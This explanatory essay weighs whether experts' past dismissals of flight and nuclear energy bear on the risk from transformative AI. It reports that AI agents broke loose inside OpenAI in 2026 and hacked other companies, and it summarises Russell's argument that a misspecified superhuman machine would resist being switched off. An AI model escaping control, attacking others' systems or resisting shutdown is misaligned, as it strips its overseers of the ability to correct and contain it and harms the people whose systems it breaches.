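# Past technological surprises as evidence about the risk from transformative AI

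## What is the argument from past surprises?

The argument from past surprises is that nobody should rely on a confident dismissal of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) today, because experts have wrongly dismissed other technologies. Leading experts called powered flight and nuclear energy impossible or remote, and both arrived within a few years. People who use the argument include Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford; Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's leading textbook.

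Yudkowsky writes of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability, while Russell writes of superintelligent AI, which would surpass that ability. Either would matter because of its effect on society, and AI whose effect would equal or exceed that of the industrial revolution is often called transformative AI. A system that could do most of the world's scientific research would be transformative, but a program that only beats every human player at chess is not.

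The feared outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), lists extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dystopia. A plague that killed half the world would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. A tyranny that no one could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody.

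### The argument as its users give it

Ord's version is the most guarded. He asks readers to remember how fast new technologies can arrive, and to be wary of anyone who calls them impossible or too distant to matter. He writes that confident dismissals by eminent scientists give people reason to doubt that a technology will work, "but not to bet our lives against it", because the scientists' record is too poor. In *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), a reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, Michael Aird quotes the passage and agrees with it, but doubts that the historical cases support it as clearly as Ord implies.

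For Ord, an expert's denial that a technology will arrive is still evidence that it won't, but not enough evidence for a decision on which survival depends. An investor might sensibly act on a denial that is right nine times in ten, but the same denial would be a bad reason to skip precautions against extinction. Part of the argument therefore depends on the stakes, and would hold even if experts forecast fairly well.

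In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell recounts how Ernest Rutherford, the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Within twenty-four hours, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concludes that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy, particularly when our future is at stake". He compares colleagues who deny that AI can reach its long-term goals to a bus driver who steers for a cliff and assures the passengers that the fuel will run out first. He also says that success in AI is not guaranteed, and in 2019 he thought it quite unlikely within the next few years.

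Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" uses much the same cases and adds an account of why experts go wrong. Yudkowsky thinks that researchers who say a machine is fifty years away mostly say so because they cannot see how to build it, which feels the same whether the machine is fifty years away or two. Progress also depends on the people who know most, so anyone outside the leading project overestimates how much is left to work out. Researchers also judge difficulty by their present tools. A physicist in 1933 split atoms by laborious bombardment and could easily assume that it would always be laborious.

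Yudkowsky supports this with an anecdote. Most members of a conference panel had agreed that AGI was very far off, and he asked them for the least impressive feat that they were confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. Yudkowsky concluded that the panelists had no model of progress behind their talk of decades. Their hesitation is weak evidence for that, because someone can be unsure which feats are two years away and still have good reason to think that AGI is decades away.

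Put together, the reasoning that the three authors share runs roughly as follows:

1. Shortly before powered flight and nuclear energy arrived, leading experts called them impossible or far away.
2. Those experts knew as much about the problem as anyone alive, so ignorance of the field does not explain their error.
3. The cases are typical enough that other confident denials by experts carry a real chance of the same error.
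4. Advanced AI today resembles flight and nuclear energy in the years before they arrived.
5. Therefore an expert's confident denial that advanced AI is possible, or near, is not a safe reason to ignore it.

The claim that the cases are typical is the hardest to defend. Forecasters compare a new case to a group of past cases, called a reference class. The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in that class. If thirty-five of the last fifty kitchen renovations in a town ran late, for example, the base rate for lateness is 70 percent. For the argument from past surprises, the obvious reference class is every technology that experts have confidently dismissed, and the base rate is the share that arrived soon afterwards anyway. A few famous failed predictions are not enough to establish that share. Aird counts four cases in all, three of them from nuclear physics, and suspects that the writers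 went looking for failed predictions, or remembered the ones that suited their point.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain, it rains about one time in ten. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague pressed him, put the chance at 10 percent. Aird points out that one such event happening does not show that Fermi forecast badly, since about one in ten of them should happen.

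Someone rolling an ordinary die until it shows a six should expect to need six more rolls on average, even just before the roll that succeeds. If inventions arrive in a similar way, some well-calibrated experts will say "decades" shortly before the event without having reasoned badly. Yudkowsky's main point still holds, because the forecast gave nobody any warning. But this possibility is a reason not to treat each famous surprise as proof that the experts of the day were foolish.

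### What people conclude from it

The most modest conclusion is that confident denials deserve little trust. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) draws only this conclusion, citing Wilbur Wright's remark that man would not fly for fifty years as an example of how experts often forecast their own fields badly. The same lesson applies to enthusiasts who promise AGI by a certain date.

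A stronger version comes from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, whose First Law holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), "only half-joking", applies the law to Russell, arguing that people should listen because a distinguished scientist calls superintelligent AI possible. Taken literally, Clarke's law makes an expert's denial a reason to expect the technology, whereas Ord draws the opposite conclusion and treats the denial as a reason for scepticism about it.

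Some readers also conclude that advanced AI may come soon. The history is consistent with this but offers little support for it. Discounting an expert's "not for fifty years" only leaves the date uncertain, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "decades" when flight really was decades away. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this uncertainty with Szilard, who could warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first one was six years away.

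Yudkowsky's essay is best known for a further thesis, that AGI may arrive without a signal that everyone accepts. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but five of eight groups of three did not react, and a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10 percent of the time. People look around to see whether others are worried, while trying to look calm themselves. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm, though it may be weaker evidence of fire than smoke, gets people to act because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He predicts that there will be signs that AGI is coming, but none that works like a fire alarm. Sceptics will always be able to respond to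 an impressive result by saying that the task was easier than people had thought, which was a reasonable thing to say about chess after a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

Past surprises support this thesis less than they support distrusting denials. Yudkowsky relies on the atomic bomb, which most people learned about from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird objects that governments built the bomb in wartime secrecy, whereas the leading AI laboratories of 2020 worked comparatively openly. The bomb is therefore poor evidence of what outsiders notice when a technology is developed more openly.

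Events since then fit the thesis fairly well. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how opinion shifted towards an early AGI around the start of 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, turned sceptical later that year, and swung back in early 2026, when many experts suddenly predicted an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI between May and July 2026 and went on to hack other companies. They still end their appeal to readers with a call for "all hands on deck", which suggests that they did not see the episode as an alarm that everybody had heard. But some disagreement remains on almost every subject, so a thesis that only unanimity could refute is unlikely to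 be refuted. A more useful question is whether a signal could persuade most experts and governments in time, and the swings of 2025 and 2026 do not answer it.

### Arrival and consequences

The most serious conclusion people draw from past surprises, that advanced AI may be catastrophic, does not follow from them. The historical premises concern whether and when a technology arrives, while a catastrophe depends on what the technology does once it exists. How badly people forecast an invention is therefore no evidence of how dangerous it will be. Experts dismissed flight and nuclear energy in much the same terms, but only nuclear physics led to a weapon that could end civilisation.

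Ord keeps arrival and consequence apart when he estimates the risk. Speaking to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he put the chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century at about 50 percent. If that happens, he gave a 20 percent chance that humanity loses control of its future. His overall figure is the product:

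0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10 percent.

If the history of flight and fission persuaded Ord to raise the chance that transformative AI arrives from 50 to 80 percent, his estimate of the total risk would rise from 10 to 16 percent. For a reader who thinks the chance of losing control is only 1 percent, the same change would raise the total from 0.5 to 0.8 percent. Ord and this reader disagree mostly about the chance of losing control, and the history of flight and fission can't settle that disagreement.

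Surprise is linked to risk in one indirect way. A technology that arrives with little warning leaves people less time to prepare, so a danger that preparation would have removed may remain. This is why the missing alarm matters so much to Yudkowsky. However, this reasoning assumes that there is a danger to prepare for, which requires a separate argument.

Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) responds to several reasons for dismissing the risk. He answers the claim that superhuman AI is impossible as he does in his book, by saying that nobody can insure against catastrophe by betting against human ingenuity. He answers the claim that it is too distant to worry about by pointing out that if an asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He answers the claim that it will be safe by arguing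 that engineers cannot write down human objectives completely, and that a machine pursuing an incomplete objective with superhuman ability would do harm and would prevent people from switching it off. History is relevant only to the claim of impossibility, while the case for danger depends on the argument about objectives.

An earlier article, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), makes the same distinction. Dafoe and Russell cite Rutherford against the claim that a powerful technology will never come to fruition, and the Chernobyl disaster against the claim that a powerful technology carries no risks. They were replying to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had surveyed other researchers on when superintelligence would arrive. 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years", and Etzioni presented this as a sign that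 few experts saw AI as a threat. Sceptics can therefore also mistake a forecast about timing for a judgement about danger. The survey had no question about threat, and Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" while regarding the risk as serious.

The book website of Yudkowsky and Soares is less careful on this point. The page about timing retells Wilbur Wright's pessimistic forecast about flight (a thousand years in this version, fifty in Ord's), adds recent cases in which AI advanced faster than forecasters expected, and reasonably concludes that nobody knows the date. A few lines later, it says, "We know that smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous." Yudkowsky and Soares argue for that claim at length in the book, but the stories about flight and forecasting don't support it, though a hurried reader could easily think they do. A companion page, *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*,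 is more careful and rejects the idea that every remote possibility of death deserves worry, since a sufficiently remote one would not be worth thinking about.

It matters whether a claim about catastrophe says that it is possible, probable or certain. A catastrophe is possible if it can happen, or if nobody has ruled it out. It is probable if its likelihood is high, and showing that takes evidence about how such things usually go or about what would cause this one. It is certain if it must happen, either whatever people do or once a stated condition is met. In *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014), Russell told the Rutherford story but said that it proves nothing about the end of the world. He asked only for a convincing argument that the possibility is more than infinitesimal. Ord's 10 percent is a probability, and on that figure humanity will more likely than not keep control of its future.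 The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asserts that catastrophe is certain if somebody builds superhuman AI.

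## What did experts say before powered flight and nuclear energy?

The historical claim behind the argument from past surprises is mostly true, but the familiar stories mix published arguments with newspaper summaries of speeches and private remarks recalled years later. They also blur what each expert denied, for example by treating a physicist's doubt that one method would produce power as a claim that no method would.

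### Powered flight

Wilbur Wright's forecast is the most striking because he disproved it himself. In a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". The brothers flew a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903. *Failures in technology forecasting?* quotes the speech from one of Ord's footnotes.

Wilbur had reason to be gloomy in 1901, because that summer's glider had produced far less lift than the brothers had calculated from published tables. Over the following months they built a small wind tunnel, measured the lift of model wings, and designed a much better glider for 1902. If Wilbur did make the remark, it was shortly before he learned what had gone wrong.

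Aird objects that the only evidence is Wilbur Wright's own recollection, seven years later. Wilbur may have made the story up because it flattered his achievement, exaggerated it without realizing, or said the words in exasperation without meaning them as a forecast. Even a sincere forecast would have been a private remark, made once in years of work, and would reveal little about the forecasts that experts publish. One reader replied in the comments that this was speculation and that Aird had no evidence against the story. That is true, but a man's account of his own success is poor evidence of how hopeless it once looked. The story is decent evidence that Wilbur was discouraged, but weaker evidence that he thought flight within fifty years was unlikely, since he went straight back to work on it.

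Simon Newcomb, an astronomer and probably the most famous American scientist of the time, published his doubts about flying machines in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901 and in *The Independent* in October 1903. His main argument was that flight gets harder as machines get bigger. If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight rises eightfold (2³) but its wing area rises only fourfold (2²), so each square metre of wing must hold up twice the weight. A design that works for a bird may therefore fail at the size needed to carry a person. Newcomb also asked how a machine that stays up only by moving fast could stop without falling.

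The geometry is correct, but it applies only to exact enlargements. A builder can give a big machine proportionally larger wings and a lighter frame, as the Wrights did with two wings, one above the other, braced with wire. Lift also rises with the square of speed, so a wing that carries twice the weight per square metre has to move only about 1.4 times (√2) as fast. To stop, the Wrights glided down and landed on skids.

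Newcomb thought that the discovery flight needed, perhaps a new metal or a new force, might well come in the twentieth century, but he doubted that existing materials would be enough. About two months after his second article, the Wrights flew a machine of wood, cloth and wire for 59 seconds. This arguably did not refute him, since he had been writing about useful vehicles, but by October 1905 they had made a flight of more than half an hour.

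Lord Kelvin, the leading British physicist of the older generation, made a stronger claim with less argument. In 1896 he declined to join the Aeronautical Society, writing that he had no faith in any air travel except ballooning, but gave no calculation. In 1902 he told an American newspaper that neither balloons nor aeroplanes would be a practical success. Popular lists usually quote him as saying "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible" in 1895, but no letter or lecture supports the attribution.

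Other famous quotations have the same problem. Ord calls the list of eminent scientists who denied flight staggering, but his only example is Wright. Yudkowsky links to a list of quotations that gives no sources. Aird looked up the first and last quotations on it. The first seemed genuine, but the search for the last turned up only inspirational web pages repeating it. Aird suspects that a large portion of such quotations may be apocryphal, though checking two is not enough to estimate the proportion.

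Such lists also leave out people who were working on the problem and thought it could be solved. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew unmanned steam-powered models in 1896 and then spent War Department money on a full-size machine, which crashed twice in late 1903. The argument from past surprises depends on skeptics who knew as much about the problem as anyone alive. Among those who doubted flight, Wilbur Wright fits that description far better than Newcomb or Kelvin, who were eminent but never built aircraft. However, the evidence for Wright's forecast is the weakest of the three.

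### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In nuclear physics, the leading authority doubted that nuclear reactions could be a source of power. Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, opened a discussion of atomic transmutation, the changing of one element into another, at a meeting of the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (2024) quotes the next day's report in *The Times*. Rutherford granted that a nuclear reaction could release much more energy than the proton that set it off, but he said that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way" and that anyone who looked for power there was talking moonshine.

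His reason was that most protons miss. Protons and nuclei both carry positive charge and repel each other, so even a fast proton usually passes the nucleus by. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts the rate of direct hits at about one in a million. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with protons at Rutherford's laboratory in 1932, and the headline of The New York Times' *ATOM TORN APART, YIELDING 60% MORE ENERGY THAN USED* (1932) gave their success rate as one in ten million. Suppose, generously, that each hit releases a hundred times the energy of one proton. The experimenter still pays for ten million protons to get one hit:

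100 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1/100,000.

The beam returns one hundred-thousandth of the energy put into it. The return would be even smaller at the headline's figure of 60 percent more energy per hit. Atomic Archive adds that Albert Einstein compared the method to shooting in the dark at scarce birds, and that Niels Bohr also doubted it would soon yield practical power.

*Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, calls Rutherford's "moonshine" remark perfectly reasonable in context. It was reasonable as a claim about proton beams, but Rutherford's contemporaries heard something broader. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in the journal *Nature*, has him warning people who look for power in atomic transmutations of any kind that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". A press cable, printed in New Zealand as the Evening Star's *MARSH OF SCIENCE* (1933), went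 further and had him saying that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. Rutherford's biographer A. S. Eve also records him saying that nobody could control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent, and adding, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so".

That last statement was a mistake, and the energy balance does not justify it. The calculation assumes that every reaction needs a fresh particle from the beam. If each reaction releases particles that set off the next, only the first needs one. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered at Rutherford's laboratory in 1932, made this conceivable, because it carries no charge and the nucleus does not repel it. According to *Atomic Transmutation*, the same address covered the neutron and its promise as a powerful weapon of research.

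In a 2011 paper quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, the historian of science John Jenkin argues that Rutherford understood that neutrons might release nuclear energy, and that his later denials were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* gives this some support, reporting Rutherford's fear that people might unleash nuclear energy before they had learned to live in peace, but he could have feared a weapon without having a policy of hiding it. Jenkin's reading does more to explain "not likely ever" than the remark about protons, which was correct and so doesn't require a secret motive.

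Ord mentions Jenkin's idea in a footnote and thinks it changes little, since a leading authority's public statements were untrustworthy either way. Aird agrees only in part. If Rutherford was concealing his view, the case shows that people should distrust experts who have a reason to play something down, but not that sincere experts forecast badly.

### What Szilard had thought of, and when

Szilard could have had the idea at any point in the six months after Rutherford's speech. Ord and Russell both have him answering Rutherford within a day, which gives the story its drama. Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), a transcript of tapes from around 1960, gives no day. In it, he recalls reading about the speech in the newspapers around the time of the meeting, pondering it as he walked the streets of London, and having the idea as he crossed Southampton Row. Alice Kimball Smith, in a portrait of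 Szilard, describes him working the idea out in early 1934, mostly in a hotel bath. Herbert Anderson, who helped to build the first reactor, dates the invention to eight years before the reactor ran, in 1934. The first firm date is 12 March 1934, when Szilard began to file patent applications.

Szilard saw that if some element absorbed one neutron and gave off two, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction, but he did not know of any such element. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because physicists had published a wrong figure for the mass of helium. When he proposed testing a large lump of beryllium, the physicist Patrick Blackett told him that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England and might try Russia.

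Modern accounts sometimes credit Szilard with more. *The atomic bomb* (2026) says his patent described the concept of an atomic bomb, and *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* reports, more cautiously, that it described a critical mass that would explode. He did work out that a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. But his worked examples paired beryllium with carbon and relied on a double neutron that nobody had observed. They would not have produced a bomb or even a working reactor, so a physicist who read the patent in 1935 could reasonably have dismissed it. Szilard assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and it stayed secret until 1949.

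Szilard eventually gave up. He tested indium, his last hope, found nothing, and on 21 December 1938 wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. At about the same time in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium has 56 protons and uranium has 92, so the uranium nucleus must have split. Szilard heard about this fission in January and reinstated the patent. He had believed in the chain reaction longer than anyone, and he abandoned it within weeks of the discovery that made it possible. Ord and Yudkowsky do not use this episode, although it supports their argument better than the famous overnight reversal does.

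Rutherford's speech also preceded the technology by much more than a day. Fission was discovered five years after the speech, the first reactor ran nine years after, and the first nuclear power station to supply a grid did so about twenty-one years after. Since Rutherford was talking about a source of power, twenty-one years is arguably the fairest measure.

Aird objects that the forecast in this case was partly self-defeating. Ord explains in a footnote that Rutherford's confidence irritated Szilard and drove him to look for a way to prove Rutherford wrong. The discovery the next day was therefore not just a coincidence, which makes Rutherford's error less astonishing. A commenter replied that this makes relying on experts look even worse, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would inspire the discovery. If dismissals regularly had this effect, the dangers that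 experts ruled out most firmly would be the ones to fear most. Aird later conceded in a footnote that the objection does not weaken every lesson from the case, since dismissals of AGI might also provoke researchers into building it.

Both sides probably give too much weight to Rutherford's provocation of Szilard. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission independently of it, and Enrico Fermi and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot then both pursued the chain reaction without needing Szilard to suggest it. If Rutherford had stayed silent in 1933, the first reactor would probably have been built at about the same time.

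### Fermi's ten percent

Around the end of January 1939, Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about the possibility that fission releases neutrons, and he asked Isidor Rabi to pass this on to Fermi. Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!", so he and Szilard went to Fermi's office at Columbia University to ask why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that uranium gave off neutrons when it split, and that a chain reaction might then follow. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it", and that if a doctor gave him a ten percent chance of dying of pneumonia, he would get excited about it.

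Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, which nobody had measured. After n steps, one fission leads to kⁿ fissions, so twenty steps produce about a million if k is 2, while the reaction dies away if k is 0.9. A physicist who was in Washington at the time recalls in a Web of Stories interview that at the very end of January nobody knew whether fission released any additional neutrons.

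There was already good reason to expect fission to release some neutrons. A nucleus of uranium-235, the rarer kind of uranium, contains 144 neutrons after absorbing one. If it splits into barium and krypton, the heaviest stable forms of those elements have only 82 and 50 neutrons, or 132 in total. The fragments therefore start with about a dozen too many and are likely to release some of them. Szilard recalled seeing this at once. But a few spare neutrons do not guarantee a chain reaction, because other nuclei may absorb them before they split anything, and more than 99 percent of natural uranium is a kind that cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. The ten percent estimate was probably too low for the release of neutrons, but it is much easier to defend for a working chain reaction.

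The answer to the first question came within about five weeks. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend and rented a gram of radium as a source of neutrons. On 3 March, after a single afternoon's work, he and Walter Zinn saw neutrons coming out of uranium. Fermi, who had thought of the possibility independently, found them too in his own experiment. The second question took longer. That spring Fermi, Szilard and Anderson concluded that a mixture of uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction, but a visitor, George Placzek, pointed out that the water would absorb too many neutrons. Fermi's reactor, built from uranium and graphite, did not run until 2 December 1942.

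Aird argued that a well-calibrated forecaster could have said 10 percent. A commenter replied that a forecast that is right in private but sounds like a dismissal misleads the public as badly as a wrong one. The commenter added that things would look very different if experts who compare worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars really meant 10 percent. Asking experts for a number, as Rabi did, is a partial remedy.

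The commenter also replied that Fermi lacked most of the information he needed, and that this would have been just as true if he had said 0.001 percent. The case does show that forecasting new technology is hard. But with so much information missing, 0.001 percent would have been a serious error, while 10 percent was not.

The doubt about memory also applies here, though Aird does not raise it. The figure comes from Szilard, who described the argument some twenty years afterward, when events had proved him right. At least he was repeating someone else's words, and the dispute about secrecy was real, since he wrote to Joliot on 2 February 1939 asking him not to publish.

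### A retelling that loses five years

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with Szilard crossing the road in September 1933. He then wonders what to do with his idea, takes it to Rabi, and hears back that Fermi thinks it is nuts. The page leaves out the five years in between, including the discovery of fission. It also has Fermi suggesting that Szilard publish the idea for all to read, including Germany's "new chancellor", Adolf Hitler, who had by then been chancellor for six years.

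When Fermi gave his answer, the question was a few weeks old, he had raised it himself at a meeting in Washington, and he was about to test it. The compressed version leaves out the years, so he seems to dismiss a well-developed idea. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what physical argument he could have had, and suspect that the idea just felt crazy to him. They also reject attempts to defend him, because people can always find plausible arguments against something true. But that does not show that his 10 percent was unreasonable given what he knew.

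Fermi won the argument about publishing in 1939, although Yudkowsky and Soares write that he lost it. He had agreed to abide by the majority, but when Joliot's group reported in *Nature* in March that fission releases neutrons, Fermi insisted that withholding the American results no longer made sense. The head of the department sided with him, and the papers appeared in April. Szilard, who wanted secrecy, got his way only in 1940, when the group withheld Fermi's finding that graphite absorbs few neutrons.

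Finally, the page calls Fermi a sceptic until almost the moment the reactor ran. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the same website, gives a different impression of Fermi, who by then understood the process better than anyone. In its account, he told his team to pull a control rod out twelve more inches and predicted that the radioactivity would climb without levelling off. It then doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes, a rise of about 16,000 times.

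Szilard later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative in 1939. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions. Given a 10 percent chance that it would work, and with a war coming, Szilard's policy was better, even if uranium had turned out to release no neutrons.

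### Who knew before Hiroshima

Aird objects that wartime secrecy makes the bomb a special case, and also thinks that more people knew about it than Yudkowsky's essay implies. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own nuclear weapons programmes, and Soviet leaders knew about the German and American ones. But Aird grants that the number of people who knew was still very small. Harry Truman learned of the bomb only when he became president, and most of the people who worked on it did not know what they were making.

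The idea of an atomic bomb was much less secret than the project to build one. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs destroying the world's great cities in *The World Set Free*, a novel he wrote in 1913 and Szilard read in 1932. Wellerstein (2014), in *Death dust, 1941*, says one of the biggest misconceptions about the period is that nobody outside classified circles had thought of nuclear weapons before Hiroshima. Anyone who read *Nature* in the spring of 1939 could learn that fission releases neutrons and that a chain reaction might follow. After governments took over the work, readers could no longer find out how far it had got.

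Some officials had an early warning and did little with it. Fermi briefed a US Navy committee in March 1939, and afterwards one of the Navy's advisers telephoned a colleague to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. When Szilard asked for money in July, the Navy replied that it had almost no way to support such research. Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August, reached him in October, and Roosevelt then appointed a committee. The bomb astonished the public in August 1945. It was less of a surprise to physicists who had followed the journals in 1939, because they knew it might be possible, though they could not tell whether anyone was close to building one.

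| Case | What the expert denied or doubted | Stated confidence | Time until it happened | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelvin, 1896 | Any air travel except ballooning | No faith in it at all; no number | 7 years | Good for the letter; the famous one-line version has no known source |
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | Human flight within fifty years | A flat statement; no number | 2 years | Weak: his own memory, in 1908, of a private remark |
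| Newcomb, 1901 and 1903 | A useful flying machine made from known materials | Strong doubt, with room for new discoveries | 2 months from the second article to the first flight; 2 years to flights of half an hour | Good: signed articles with reasons |
| Rutherford, 1933 | Power from atomic transmutation | "Moonshine"; elsewhere "not likely ever" | 9 years to a reactor; about 21 to a power station | Good for the speech, through press reports; its scope and sincerity are open to dispute |
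| Fermi, 1939 | Release of neutrons in fission, and a chain reaction | 10 percent chance that it would work | About 5 weeks to the neutrons; just under 4 years to the chain reaction | Fair: Szilard's memory about twenty years later |

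## How often does technology jump ahead of its trend?

The errors of five famous doubters show that experts can misjudge a technology, but not how often technology outruns expectations. A full list of the inventions that experts have dismissed would be hard to compile, so researchers have instead counted discontinuities, which are easier to measure. A discontinuity is a sudden jump in a measured trend, and its size is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. This differs from a surprise, which depends on what people expected. People following a trend can correctly predict a jump, and experts can be surprised by an invention that doesn't move any trend very far.

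### Measuring a jump

The most detailed count is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by the research group AI Impacts, which Katja Grace and colleagues there kept expanding until 2020. They wanted to know whether AI is likely to advance in sudden leaps. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected about ninety candidate cases by asking for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty for good ones, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. For each case they investigated, they looked for something measurable, such as the pounds of cotton that one worker could clean in a day with Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They left out many candidates because they could find no data.

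To size a jump, the researchers first estimated how fast the measure had been improving, usually by treating its growth as linear or exponential. In their own example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800:

(800 − 600) ÷ 2 = 100 years of progress

100 − 5 = 95 years ahead of the trend.

They subtract the five years that have passed because the old trend would have produced that much progress anyway. They call a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a bigger one large, so this one is moderate but close to large. If the measure had been rising by 20 units a year, the same jump to 800 would have put it only five years ahead of the trend, and they would not have counted it.

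An apparent jump can also come from a bad guess about the earlier trend. If the old data are sparse or scattered, many different lines fit them, so a new point far from one of those lines is weak evidence of a jump. The researchers therefore called a jump robust only when one of them judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. For example, AI Impacts measured several large jumps in European book production, including one after the invention of printing, but counted none as robust because the estimates are rather noisy and fifty or a hundred years apart.

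### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 discontinuities, each worth at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32 percent), while 18 trends had no discontinuities. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) traces the 14 to ten events, some of which affected more than one trend.

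| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
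| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying people or weapons across the Atlantic | 351 (for weapons) |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
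| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The researchers went looking for jumps, so the 32 percent is not an estimate for technology in general. Similarly, counting accidents only at junctions that friends had named as dangerous would overstate the danger of an ordinary junction. This distortion, called a selection effect, arises when people choose examples because they show the thing under study. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The bound is loose partly because the researchers examined some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it. Grace also expects the data to contain many small errors, but would be surprised if correcting them added or removed more than three of the ten events.

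### Why trends jump

The power of explosives jumped because physicists had found a new source of energy. Over about a thousand years, chemists went from explosives half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to ones twice as powerful, which is two doublings. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which is roughly eleven more doublings. At the earlier rate of five hundred years per doubling, that is about 5,500 years of progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gets about 7,000 years from fuller data, and more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

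This jump in explosive power came from the enormous gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguishes it from the suddenness of a chain reaction, in which a single pile of uranium can go quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive once there is enough material in one place. Yudkowsky has the chain reaction in mind when he compares AI to nuclear energy.

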